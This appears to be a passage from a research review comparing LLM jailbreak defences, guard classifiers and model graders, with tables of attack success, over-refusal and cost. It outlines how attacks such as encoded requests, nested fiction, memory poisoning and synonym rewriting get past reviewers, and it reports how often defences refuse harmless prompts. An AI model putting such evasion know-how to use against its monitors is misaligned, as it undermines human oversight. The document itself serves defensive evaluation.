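| ActorAttack | 42% |

Zeng and colleagues expected the type of attack to matter little to a reviewer that reads only the reply. These figures partly support this, although GuardReasoner also sees the prompt. The miss rate stays fairly low for attacks that only disguise the request. It is much higher when the reply is harder to judge, either because of its language or because the harm lies in the conversation as a whole. Llama Guard did far worse in Bengali, with a miss rate of about 98%.

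The study also reports the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, but this measure can't be used to rank reviewers that read prompts against reviewers that read replies. For prompt reviewers, it counts every attack prompt they let through, including those the protected model then refuses. For reply reviewers, it equals the attack success rate in every column. The paper nevertheless names GuardReasoner, when applied to replies, as the best overall.

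The researchers fitted GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack to the protected model alone, and the web, Bengali and ActorAttack prompts were fixed in advance. Only TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming could respond to the reviewer. Low figures for the other six attacks measure how reviewers cope with an attacker who does not know about them.

### Self-Eval and other defences in a newer test

Mia and colleagues published their comparison in September 2026. They built an agent in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the tools, and either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final reply. For the jailbreak test, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the first 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard set. GPT-5-mini graded the replies, with manual checks, and any reply that gave meaningful help counted as a successful attack.

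Self-Eval is the defence closest to a plain reviewer. Mia and colleagues do not describe its instructions, but the name fits the method in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024), where a second model reads the prompt, the reply or both and classifies the content as harmful or not. Three other defences also involve checking. Erase-and-Check removes words from the prompt and repeatedly checks what is left. PARDEN asks the model to repeat its own reply and treats a refusal as a warning. Intention Analysis, as the name suggests, works out what the user wants, though it may not use a separate reviewer. The table gives attack success in per cent.

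| Attack | No defence | Self-Eval | Erase-and-Check | PARDEN | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (optimised templates) | 76 | 44 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR (rewrites by another model) | 22 | 10 | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 40 | 38 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 42 | 26 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
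| CodeChameleon (requests hidden in code) | 62 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| ICA (examples of compliance) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbroken (based on Wei and colleagues) | 22 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Average | 34.0 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Self-Eval roughly halved the average attack success rate, but few individual attacks fell by close to half. It stopped Cipher completely, cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 44%, and left TAP and Jailbroken almost unchanged, with one fewer success out of 50 each.

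The Cipher result is weak evidence that a reviewer can read encoded text, because almost any change to the system makes the attack fail. Fourteen of the 16 defences cut its success rate to 0%, including Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

Self-Eval's poor result against TAP is harder to dismiss. TAP writes fluent prompts and keeps only those that stay on topic and seem promising, so they show few outward signs of an attack. Optimised suffixes, by contrast, are often gibberish. When Brown and colleagues tested them, a reviewing model cut attack success on Vicuna-7B from 95% to 0%. Their reviewers blocked no more than 2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but between 68% and 100% of harmless prompts with one of these suffixes attached. This suggests that the reviewers were reacting partly to the strange text, not only to harm in the request.

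Brown and colleagues also found that attacks can succeed more often when the attacker optimises them against the reviewer as well.

With only 50 prompts per attack, small differences could be due to chance. A measured rate of 38% is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 52%, and a measured 0% with a true rate of up to about 7%. Self-Eval's improvement on AutoDAN is too large to be chance, but the apparent rise in PAIR's success under Erase-and-Check, from 11 prompts to 14, could be chance.

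### What the lower attack rates cost

Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal with the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, and counted partial refusals as refusals. Their figures cover the whole system, so they include refusals by the protected model. The last two defences in the table, Self-Reminder and SafeProbing, are not reviewers and are included for comparison. SafeProbing checks for signs of danger inside the protected model while that model writes its response.

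| Defence | Average attack success, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen | Seconds per prompt, Llama | Seconds per prompt, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 13.6 | 72.4 |
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 14.4 | 73.3 |
| Erase-and-Check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 2.8% | 19.2 | 86.3 |
| PARDEN | 5.3% | 17.6% | 50.0% | 123.3 | 91.9 |
| Intention Analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 15.7 | 164.9 |
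| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 14.2 | 71.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% | 14.7 | 67.4 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 15.5 | 140.7 |

Intention Analysis stopped far more attacks than Self-Eval, but it also made the Llama system refuse nearly a third of harmless prompts. On Qwen it more than doubled the response time. SafeProbing had the best balance on Llama, with low attack success, ordinary over-refusal and little delay. But it needs access to the model's internals, so developers who can reach a model only through a provider's API could not use it.

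With Llama, over-refusal fell from 20 prompts to 13 when Self-Eval was added. Self-Eval can only block replies, not turn a refusal into an answer, so the fall must have another cause, perhaps random variation between runs. The token counts are also doubtful. With Llama, total token use did not rise when Self-Eval was added, although a reviewer uses tokens to read its input. With Qwen, Self-Eval and Self-Reminder have identical token counts to two decimal places.

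A reviewer's false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the models involved. Over-refusal was higher on Llama with Erase-and-Check (46.8%, compared with 2.8% on Qwen) but higher on Qwen with PARDEN (50%, compared with 17.6% on Llama). A developer who changes the model can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will still hold.

Mia and colleagues combine security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score, as Wang and colleagues did. For Llama, Self-Eval scores highest at 97.1, followed by the system with no defence at 96.5. The undefended system ranks high because the security part of the score comes from XSTest, where the harmful requests are direct. Llama gave harmful help on only 2.5% of those requests, but on 34% of the jailbreaks. The score is therefore a fair guide for ordinary users but not for anyone facing attackers.

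The attack success rates in the two studies do not agree well. AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-3-8B in the study by Wang and colleagues, but 76% of the time on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B in the study by Mia and colleagues. GCG succeeded 13% of the time in the first study and 0% in the second. The studies used different grading rules, harmful questions and attack settings, and Mia and colleagues placed the model inside an agent, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them. All four protected models are small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

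### Why Prompt Guard behaved so differently

Results for Prompt Guard differ most sharply between the studies. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it blocked about 2% of OR-Bench prompts and let through 94% of TAP prompts aimed at Llama-3. In tests by Mia and colleagues, it blocked every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every attack, so its 0% attack success rate should not count as a good result.

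A likely cause is the choice of label. Wang and colleagues used the first version of the classifier, which labels text as benign, injection or jailbreak, according to Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override a model's instructions. "Injection" covers anything that looks like a command to a model, and Meta intended it for web pages and other outside text, where such commands would be out of place. The card recommends filtering users' own messages on "jailbreak" alone. Those messages are normally instructions to the model, so a system that also blocks "injection" could refuse many ordinary requests.

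Mia and colleagues do not give the version, label or threshold they used, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It fits Meta's later decision to drop the injection label, though. Meta says in the model card for the second version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, that the label's objective was "too broad to be useful".

The threshold may also affect the results. On an outside set of English prompts, the first version caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Meta advised developers who found that rate too high to raise the threshold or train the classifier further on their own data. Raising the threshold can cause the classifier to miss many more attacks. In a later test by Meta, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. Both versions took about 92 milliseconds to check a text of 512 tokens.

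The first version of Prompt Guard also often mistook harmless text for an attack when it contained certain words. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, such as "ignore", and generated 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. Prompt Guard and three other open classifiers each classified fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Llama Guard 3 and a commercial filter did much better on the sentences but missed more attacks.

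Li and Liu traced the errors to a shortcut: the classifier treats a single word as proof of an attack. They fed their own classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find the ones it flagged. They then trained it on 1,000 harmless texts built from those tokens. The new classifier averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and harmless sentences containing trigger words.

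Mia and colleagues found that Prompt Guard passed none of the XSTest prompts. Trigger words alone can't explain this result, because Prompt Guard passed some sentences even when they were written to provoke false alarms. A wrong label or some other error in the set-up is more plausible.

### Safe replies from agents that act unsafely

In a chat, blocking the final reply usually prevents the harm, but an agent may already have searched the web, written to its memory or called a tool by the time there is a reply to review. Mia and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, using three attacks and harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. AgenticRed evolves jailbreak prompts automatically. MINJA uses ordinary queries to plant harmful material in the agent's memory for it to retrieve later. TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps and adjusts them after feedback.

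| Attack | Harmful final replies, no defence | With Self-Eval | Unsafe stage measured | Unsafe, no defence | With Self-Eval | Seconds, no defence | With Self-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 0% | Planning | 35.1% | 26.1% | 338 | 573 |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 0% | Memory | 93.2% | 95.7% | 33 | 104 |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 0% | Planning | 91.5% | 93.6% | 122 | 503 |

No harmful final reply got past Self-Eval, which made it a perfect defence by the usual measure, but under MINJA and TRACE more than 90% of the memories or plans were still unsafe. The agent retrieved the planted material in every case. Under TRACE, 79% of its task-related tool interactions were unsafe with Self-Eval, compared with 68% without it. This difference is probably noise, because each rate comes from about 50 tasks or fewer, but there is no sign that reviewing the reply made the earlier stages safer.

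TRACE also shows that an attack can appear to fail if only the final replies are measured. Without any defence, it slightly lowered the share of harmful final replies, from 13.5% to 11.5%, but raised unsafe planning from 26% to 91%.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. An unsafe plan that ends in a refusal may harm nobody. Unsafe content stored in the agent's memory can affect later conversations, and blocking a reply does not recall an email the agent has already sent. The experiment ran in an isolated environment, so it measured unsafe steps rather than real damage.

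Self-Eval added 71 seconds per task under MINJA, 235 under AgenticRed and 381 under TRACE. Part of the increase under the last two may come from the attacks, which continue after a failed reply. MINJA gives a cleaner comparison because it barely slowed the undefended agent. Even so, Self-Eval tripled the time per task under MINJA, whereas on XSTest it added less than a second per prompt. The agent tests included no harmless tasks, so we can't tell how often Self-Eval would have blocked legitimate work while achieving its 0%.

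A reviewer can prevent harmful actions only if it checks each action before the agent carries it out, as the judges in Yang's experiment did. Mia and colleagues describe several systems that work this way but did not test them. One of these, Progent, uses fixed rules instead of a language model to compare every tool call with a list of permitted tools and inputs. It does not cover harm that consists only of text, so a developer would still need something to review the reply. If a language model reviews each step instead, the delay grows with the number of steps, and each check adds a chance that a false alarm will stop a legitimate task.

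## Newer multi-agent defences tested by their designers

AutoDefense handles every reply the same way, however many attacks it has seen. Designs from 2025 and 2026 add a memory of past attacks, rules the system writes for itself, misleading answers, or a debate over a written policy. Their designers report better results than earlier defences. An ablation, which tests a system with one part removed, can show whether the extra agents explain the improvement. Most of these studies omit the most important ablation, a single reviewer running on the same model.

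### GuardrailAgent and its three knowledge bases

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe a system with an input agent that checks prompts and an output agent that checks replies. Both compare new text with stored material, which the system collects from the web automatically. One knowledge base holds about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, another holds summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and a third holds about 900 replies that earlier jailbreaks produced. A message goes through the following steps:

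1. The input agent finds the three stored prompts most similar to the message and blocks the message if the match is close.
2. Otherwise, it compares the message with the attack strategies in the paper summaries and blocks it if one of them fits.
3. If the message passes, the protected model replies. The output agent lets refusals through and compares any other reply with the stored harmful ones.
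4. If the output agent blocks a reply, the system saves the prompt so that the input agent can recognise similar prompts later.

The main test used 1,440 prompts, made by disguising the same 160 harmful requests with each of nine attack methods. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and protected ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. GuardrailAgent flagged the prompt or its reply in 93.9% of cases, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The table also shows what the knowledge bases already contained about each attack.

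| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent | Related material already stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 49.0% | 100% | Dataset the template comes from |
| DevMode (role-play template) | 64.8% | 100% | Dataset the template comes from |
| AutoDAN (optimised templates) | 71.9% | 100% | Paper |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 86.3% | 100% | None listed |
| Combination (encoding and a forced opening) | 96.7% | 99.4% | Paper |
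| Base64 (encoding) | 100% | 98.1% | Paper |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 61.9% | 93.8% | Prompts and paper |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 50.6% | 78.1% | Paper |
| PAIR (rewrites by another model) | 66.9% | 75.6% | Prompts and paper |

Chang and colleagues present the system as a defence against new attacks, but this test uses mostly known ones. The stored prompts may contain different requests from the test prompts, but the paper reports no check for duplicates. The overlap probably matters most for fixed templates, where a new prompt differs from a stored one only in the request. Prompt Guard, a classifier that needs much less compute, also caught every AIM, DevMode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompt, so the perfect scores on those four attacks are weak evidence for a multi-agent design.

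Stored examples help less when another model rewrites each prompt. GuardrailAgent caught 70.0% to 76.9% of PAIR attacks, depending on which of the three models it protected, even though its knowledge bases contained both PAIR prompts and the PAIR paper. It did better than Llama Guard 4 on PAIR and TAP with all three models. It also caught 87.5% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks from real interactions, while Llama Guard 4 caught 54.0%.

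### What the output agent adds

The detection rates above include prompts that the protected model would have refused anyway. Chang and colleagues also ran a test using only the prompts that had led ChatGLM3-6B to give harmful replies, which gives a result closer to a true miss rate.

| Defence | Missed by the prompt check | Share of the rest caught by the reply check | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
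| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% |
| AutoDefense | No prompt check | 47.3% | 52.7% |

GuardrailAgent's miss rate is nearly twice the 6.1% that its headline detection rate implies, but it is still by far the lowest of the four. AutoDefense caught a larger share of the replies it reviewed than GuardrailAgent's output agent did. But AutoDefense reviewed all the harmful replies, whereas the output agent reviewed only those that the input agent had failed to prevent, which were probably harder to catch. Running AutoDefense behind the same input agent would have given a fair comparison.

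The input agent provided almost all of the protection. On the full set of attack prompts, adding the output agent raised detection by 0.8 percentage points for ChatGLM3-6B, 2.2 for Vicuna-7B and 2.0 for GPT-3.5. Switching the agents from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger effect, lowering overall detection for ChatGLM3-6B from 93.9% to 87.8%.

Chang and colleagues also tested the input agent's two checks separately. The paper summaries alone were enough to catch most attacks, but the stored prompts were more useful against PAIR and TAP. The study did not test GPT-4.1-mini as a plain reviewer with a short instruction to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of GuardrailAgent's lead over Llama Guard 4 comes from its design and how much from a more capable model.

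### Learning from missed attacks

To test the feedback loop, Chang and colleagues started with an untrained system and cut off its outside sources. The input agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The rate started so low because the agent had nothing stored and therefore almost nothing to compare a message with. Detection of AIM, DevMode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz approached 100% after a few examples, but stayed much lower for TAP and PAIR.

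The loop can learn only from attacks that the output agent catches. In the test on successful jailbreaks, it caught about one in six of those that had passed the input agent. If the output agent blocks a harmless reply, the system may also save a harmless prompt as an attack and later block others like it. The feedback test used only attack prompts, so it could not detect this problem.

Another test simulated attackers who know that the system compares prompts with stored ones. GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer closely matched a stored one. This worked for 232 of the 1,440 prompts, but only 48 of them also got past the rest of the input agent, and 20 produced harmful replies. The result is encouraging, but the rewriting stopped as soon as a prompt passed the comparison and never used feedback from the rest of the input agent, which a more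 determined attacker would also try to get past.

### False alarms and delay

GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, and most were ordinary requests, such as one for an email asking a professor for more time. Like the harmless items in the original AutoDefense test, none were chosen to sound dangerous, so GuardrailAgent probably blocks more than 1.6% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

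About 100 of the prompts used harmless role play, including both false alarms printed in the paper. One asked for a debugging exercise for interns and the other for a one-day itinerary in Rome. They matched stored "jailbreaks" that look like ordinary prompts for a coding tutor and a travel planner, so the system seems to have copied labelling errors from its sources. Chang and colleagues point out that most of the blocked prompts did not make modern models produce anything unsafe, but this only confirms that those prompts were false alarms.

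The input agent takes 6.8 seconds and the output agent 3.6, mostly because of calls to an outside provider. An ordinary user waits for both, which adds 10.4 seconds to the protected model's reply time. AutoDefense with three agents took 8.0 seconds. Reviewing an attack that the input agent blocks costs about $0.006, while reviewing a harmless message with both agents costs about $0.009, or $9,000 per million messages.

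### Writing rules about attack methods

The framework in Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) stores general rules instead of individual prompts. One agent identifies the kind of disguise in a prompt and selects up to two relevant rules. A second agent uses them to choose a normal answer, a soft refusal for moderate risks or a hard refusal for serious ones. A third writes the reply accordingly. A fourth, the reflection agent, scores the reply for harm from 1 to 10 and writes a new rule if the score is 7 or more. The rule describes the disguise rather than the topic, so a rule learned from a computer hacking request in a nested story can help the system refuse a firearms question in the same kind of story.

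The memory starts empty, so the first attack of each kind may succeed. The published algorithm returns the reply to the user even if the reflection agent has just judged it harmful. Blocking that reply would turn the reflection agent into an ordinary reviewer, but Hu and Hooi did not test how well it would work alone.

They tested the framework on 520 harmful requests with four attack methods. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B as the protected model. It includes AegisLLM, a multi-agent defence from 2025 that automatically improves its agents' prompts.

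| Attack | No defence | AutoDefense | AegisLLM | Self-evolving framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 14.6 | 8.3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| CodeChameleon (requests hidden in code) | 57.0 | 18.3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested requests) | 27.0 | 10.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 30.4 | 18.0 | 1 | 0.4 |

AegisLLM has an average attack success rate of 2.0%, almost as low as the new framework's 1.6%. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a memory of past attacks is evidently not necessary for a result this good. A cruder measure counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and on that measure AegisLLM's rate for FlipAttack is 61%. Most of those replies were apparently not harmful, since a grading model classified only 1% of them as successful attacks.

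The order of the prompts also favoured a system that learns. Hu and Hooi sent one attack method at a time, so a rule learned from an early failure applied to all the remaining prompts. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the protected model, attack success fell to almost zero after the first 20 prompts. Real traffic would mix many kinds of attack with a much larger number of harmless requests. Some Gemini results also need explaining, because an attack success rate of 0.1% would be about half a prompt out of 520.

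The ablation removed rule selection, the policy decision and reflection in turn, and attack success rose substantially each time in tests using CodeChameleon attacks on two small models. This is good evidence that the parts depend on one another, but it does not show that the defence needs several agents, since one agent might select a rule and choose the response in a single step. Hu and Hooi describe the memory as their contribution and the division into agents as a way of implementing it.

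Their appendix reports that over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 3.6% to 9.6% once the memory held rules for all four attacks, although their abstract states that it does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the rise to the first agent mistaking phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. That may be where the error starts, but the mistake could not trigger a rule when the memory was empty. They also say the framework resists an attack combining several disguises, but they give no figures for it.

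AegisLLM's designers, Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, report a false-refusal rate of 7.9% on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The self-evolving framework was tested on a different set, so this does not show that AegisLLM refuses fewer harmless prompts. Hu and Hooi tested AegisLLM only on attacks and give no figures for its cost. Their own framework makes 3.07 times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long. The number of calls looks low, because labelling the prompt, choosing a policy and writing the reply already take three calls, and the algorithm also has the reflection agent's judge score every reply.

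### Misleading the attacker

An attacker who gets a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can try something else. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, try to hide the failure by giving suspected attackers answers that seem helpful but contain nothing usable. One agent stalls with vague replies, another writes the misleading answers, a third records the attacker's tactics, and a fourth coordinates the rest. The system targets multi-turn attacks, which reviewers that check one reply at a time often miss, and its answers become more deceptive as the conversation looks more suspicious.

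Li and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns, using seven strategies such as gradual changes of topic and false arguments. An attack counted as successful if the conversation contained at least one clearly harmful reply. The table adds up the results for the individual strategies because the paper's averages do not match them. The best alternative is whichever of four rival defences allowed the fewest successful attacks for that model.

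| Protected model | Successful attacks out of 100, HoneyTrap | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

The improvement is substantial for Llama and Gemini, but the differences for the two GPT models could easily be due to chance. All four rivals only add instructions or other text to the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether HoneyTrap is better than an ordinary reviewer. The result also depends on the grader. In Li and colleagues' own check, human graders found attack success of 6% for HoneyTrap and 5% for Self-Reminder, one of the four rivals, while a DeepSeek model found 7% and 2%. They nevertheless write that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success under every grader.

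HoneyTrap's ablation comes closest to varying the number of agents. It starts with the agent that writes misleading replies, adds either the stalling agent or the coordinator, and then tests all four agents together. The full system had the lowest attack success and made the attacker use the most tokens. But the last step adds two agents at once, so the separate effect of the record-keeping agent is unknown. The ablation also doesn't include a single agent that recognises the attack and simply refuses.

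Li and colleagues count a conversation as misleading if a grading model scores at least one reply exactly 2 on a five-point harm scale. By this measure, 53% to 67% of HoneyTrap's conversations were misleading. No human attackers took part, so the study does not show whether the replies would deceive people.

The harmless test consisted of 100 ordinary conversations about subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Graders gave the replies average helpfulness scores of 7.06 to 8.39, depending on the protected model, but the paper gives neither a false-alarm rate nor scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. This is a serious gap because a false alarm from HoneyTrap could do more damage than a refusal. Users can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, but they may not realise that anything is wrong with a deliberately empty answer. The agents add 1.2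 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange, which Li and colleagues regard as useful because it slows attackers down.

### Debating a written policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to retrain a guard model when a provider changes its rules by retrieving the three most relevant passages from policy documents. One agent then argues that a reply is dangerous, another defends it, and each answers the other in a second round. A judge gives the reply two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaches of policy and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

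The main test used 1,785 prompts with stored replies from eight datasets, so it measures how well CourtGuard classifies text, not how many attacks succeed against a working system. The paper reports both missed harmful items and harmless items wrongly flagged, and it includes results for a single judge that reasons before giving a verdict. The rates below come from the paper's counts for 817 harmful and 968 harmless items.

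| Reviewer | Missed, GPT-OSS-20B | False alarms, GPT-OSS-20B | Missed, Llama-3-70B | False alarms, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning judge | 16.3% | 16.4% | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| CourtGuard, one round | 16.4% | 13.2% | 28.2% | 5.4% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 13.8% | 15.0% | 24.1% | 6.4% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds of debate slightly reduced both false alarms and missed harmful replies. With Llama-3-70B, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful replies. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a single Llama judge lenient enough to match the two-round false-alarm rate would miss about 29% of harmful replies, compared with 24.1% for CourtGuard. CourtGuard is therefore a modest improvement with either model.

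Some or all of CourtGuard's advantage over the single judge may come from the policy text, which the single judge did not have. The paper's ablation changes the policy documents but never removes the debate. Without any policy text, the GPT-OSS-20B version of CourtGuard was right on 78% to 86% of items in the ablation's three larger datasets, while the single judge was right on 88% to 89%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a single model trained to follow a written policy, did as well as CourtGuard in two other tests. Both were right about 92% of the time on human-labelled replies to nine kinds of prompt, and both scored 90% when the policy was Wikipedia's rule against vandalism. A provider may therefore not need a debate to change its rules without retraining.

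A two-round debate takes five model calls for each reply, compared with one for a single judge, and Suleymanov and colleagues list the extra delay as a limitation. To save time, CourtGuard automatically passes any reply that contains a stock refusal phrase. This could let through replies that refuse and then comply, like those that misled the reviewers in Wit and Pang's experiment.

### What designers' own tests can show

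The five defences are hard to rank because each faced different attacks and harmless text.

| Defence | Attacks | Result on attacks | Harmless test | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | Nine methods, plus prompts from real interactions | 11.5% of successful jailbreaks missed | 1,000 everyday prompts | 1.6% | 10.4 seconds, $0.009 |
| Self-evolving framework | Four methods | 0.1% to 3.5% attack success | XSTest | 3.6%, rising to 9.6% | 3.07 times the calls, 1.43 times the delay |
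| AegisLLM | The same four methods | 1% to 4% attack success | PHTest | 7.9% | Not measured by Hu and Hooi |
| HoneyTrap | 100 multi-turn conversations | 6% to 12% attack success | 100 ordinary conversations | Not reported | 1.2 to 1.5 seconds |
| CourtGuard | Stored replies from eight datasets | 13.8% to 28.2% missed | Harmless items in the same datasets | 5.4% to 15.0% | Five calls with two rounds |

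Most of the protected models were old or small. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose models with weak safety training to see the guardrail's effect more clearly, but this also filled the test with crude attacks. A fixed role-play template that works on ChatGLM3-6B would probably fail against a leading model of late 2026, even if the reviewer missed it. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are likely to be more varied and more carefully worded, and GuardrailAgent did worst on attacks of that kind.

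The choice of baseline can also make a new defence look better than it is. In Zeng and colleagues' test of their own AutoDefense, the three-agent version missed about 14% of harmful replies. AutoDefense missed 53% in Chang and colleagues' test, and in Hu and Hooi's it failed to stop between a third and three fifths of the successful attacks on Qwen. Differences in the attacks and models may explain these gaps, but designers also have little reason to tune a rival's system as carefully as their own. AegisLLM's low attack success rate is more convincing in this respect, because the designers of a competing defence reported it.

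## How reliable the graders and the harmless test prompts are

Changing the grader or the set of harmless prompts can alter a result more than adding a reviewer does.

### Debating judges compared with human labels

When a language model is the grader, a reviewer can score well by agreeing with the grader, even where the grader is wrong. HAJailBench avoids this problem because people labelled its 11,100 replies to harmful requests. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built it in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. They sent 100 harmful requests to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both without a jailbreak and with 11 jailbreak methods.

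One person first scored each reply for harm from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored it too, and if the three scores spanned more than two points, two more people scored the reply without seeing the models' scores. The final label was the band that most of the human scores fell into: safe (1–4), suspicious (5–6) or unsafe (7–10).

Lin and colleagues then tested a debate much like CourtGuard's. Their system filters out obvious refusals, picks five aspects of safety that suit the case and strips distracting text from the reply. A critic and a defender then argue for up to three rounds before a judge gives a score. All the debating agents use the same model.

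The study measures agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of replies on which the grader and the human label agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Grader | κ | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single judge | 0.76 | $9.03 |
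| Qwen3-14B, no debate or preparation | 0.52 | $0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, two rounds | 0.71 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, four rounds | 0.73 | $4.36 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.72 | $4.66 |
| JailJudge on Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | $4.30 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the gain from debate, and rounds beyond the third added nothing. Three rounds cost 3.3 times as much as the same judge without a debate. A single GPT-4o judge agreed with people slightly more often than the three-round debate did, but cost a little over twice as much.

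This is some of the best evidence that extra agents can improve a verdict, because people supplied the labels and the model stayed the same. But JailJudge, an earlier system that combines several judges' verdicts by voting, did no better than the judge without a debate and cost about as much as the full debate. Adding agents seems to have helped only when they argued opposite sides. The debate also produces more text than a single judgment, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, as in AutoDefense.

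κ combines both kinds of error, so a developer choosing a reviewer can't tell whether the improvement comes mostly from fewer missed attacks or mostly from fewer false alarms. The comparison may also favour GPT-4o a little, because its scores helped decide which human labels were rechecked. Nobody checked the first labeller's mistakes when GPT-4o and DeepSeek made the same ones.

### How often model graders are wrong

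Studies differ on how reliable model graders are. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models scored the harmfulness of 80 examples of model reasoning. They gave exactly the same score as a person 85% of the time, while people matched one another 81% of the time. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three models agreed with one expert or the other on 88.5% to 97.1%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found much lower agreement, between 62% and 71%, when they asked models which of two texts was safer. On self-harm, every model scored below 60%.

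A grader can agree with a reference grader on most labels and still fail to detect compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same 900 replies to attacks as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 1.0% of the replies as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labelled 24.8% that way. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that every attack had failed. It still agreed with the study's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the labels in that set, because most replies were plain refusals.

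Stronger graders may also undercount compliance. Human labels on a sample of the second set implied a compliance rate of 28.2%, while Gemini's labels on the same items implied 14.9%. The people used a slightly different set of labels, so not all of this gap is error.

The small graders often mistook harmful answers written as stories or historical accounts for evasions. In the first set, Gemini found 26 successful attacks that used fictional framing, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B both missed all of them. If a grader makes more mistakes on some attack families than on others, those mistakes may explain part of any measured difference between families.

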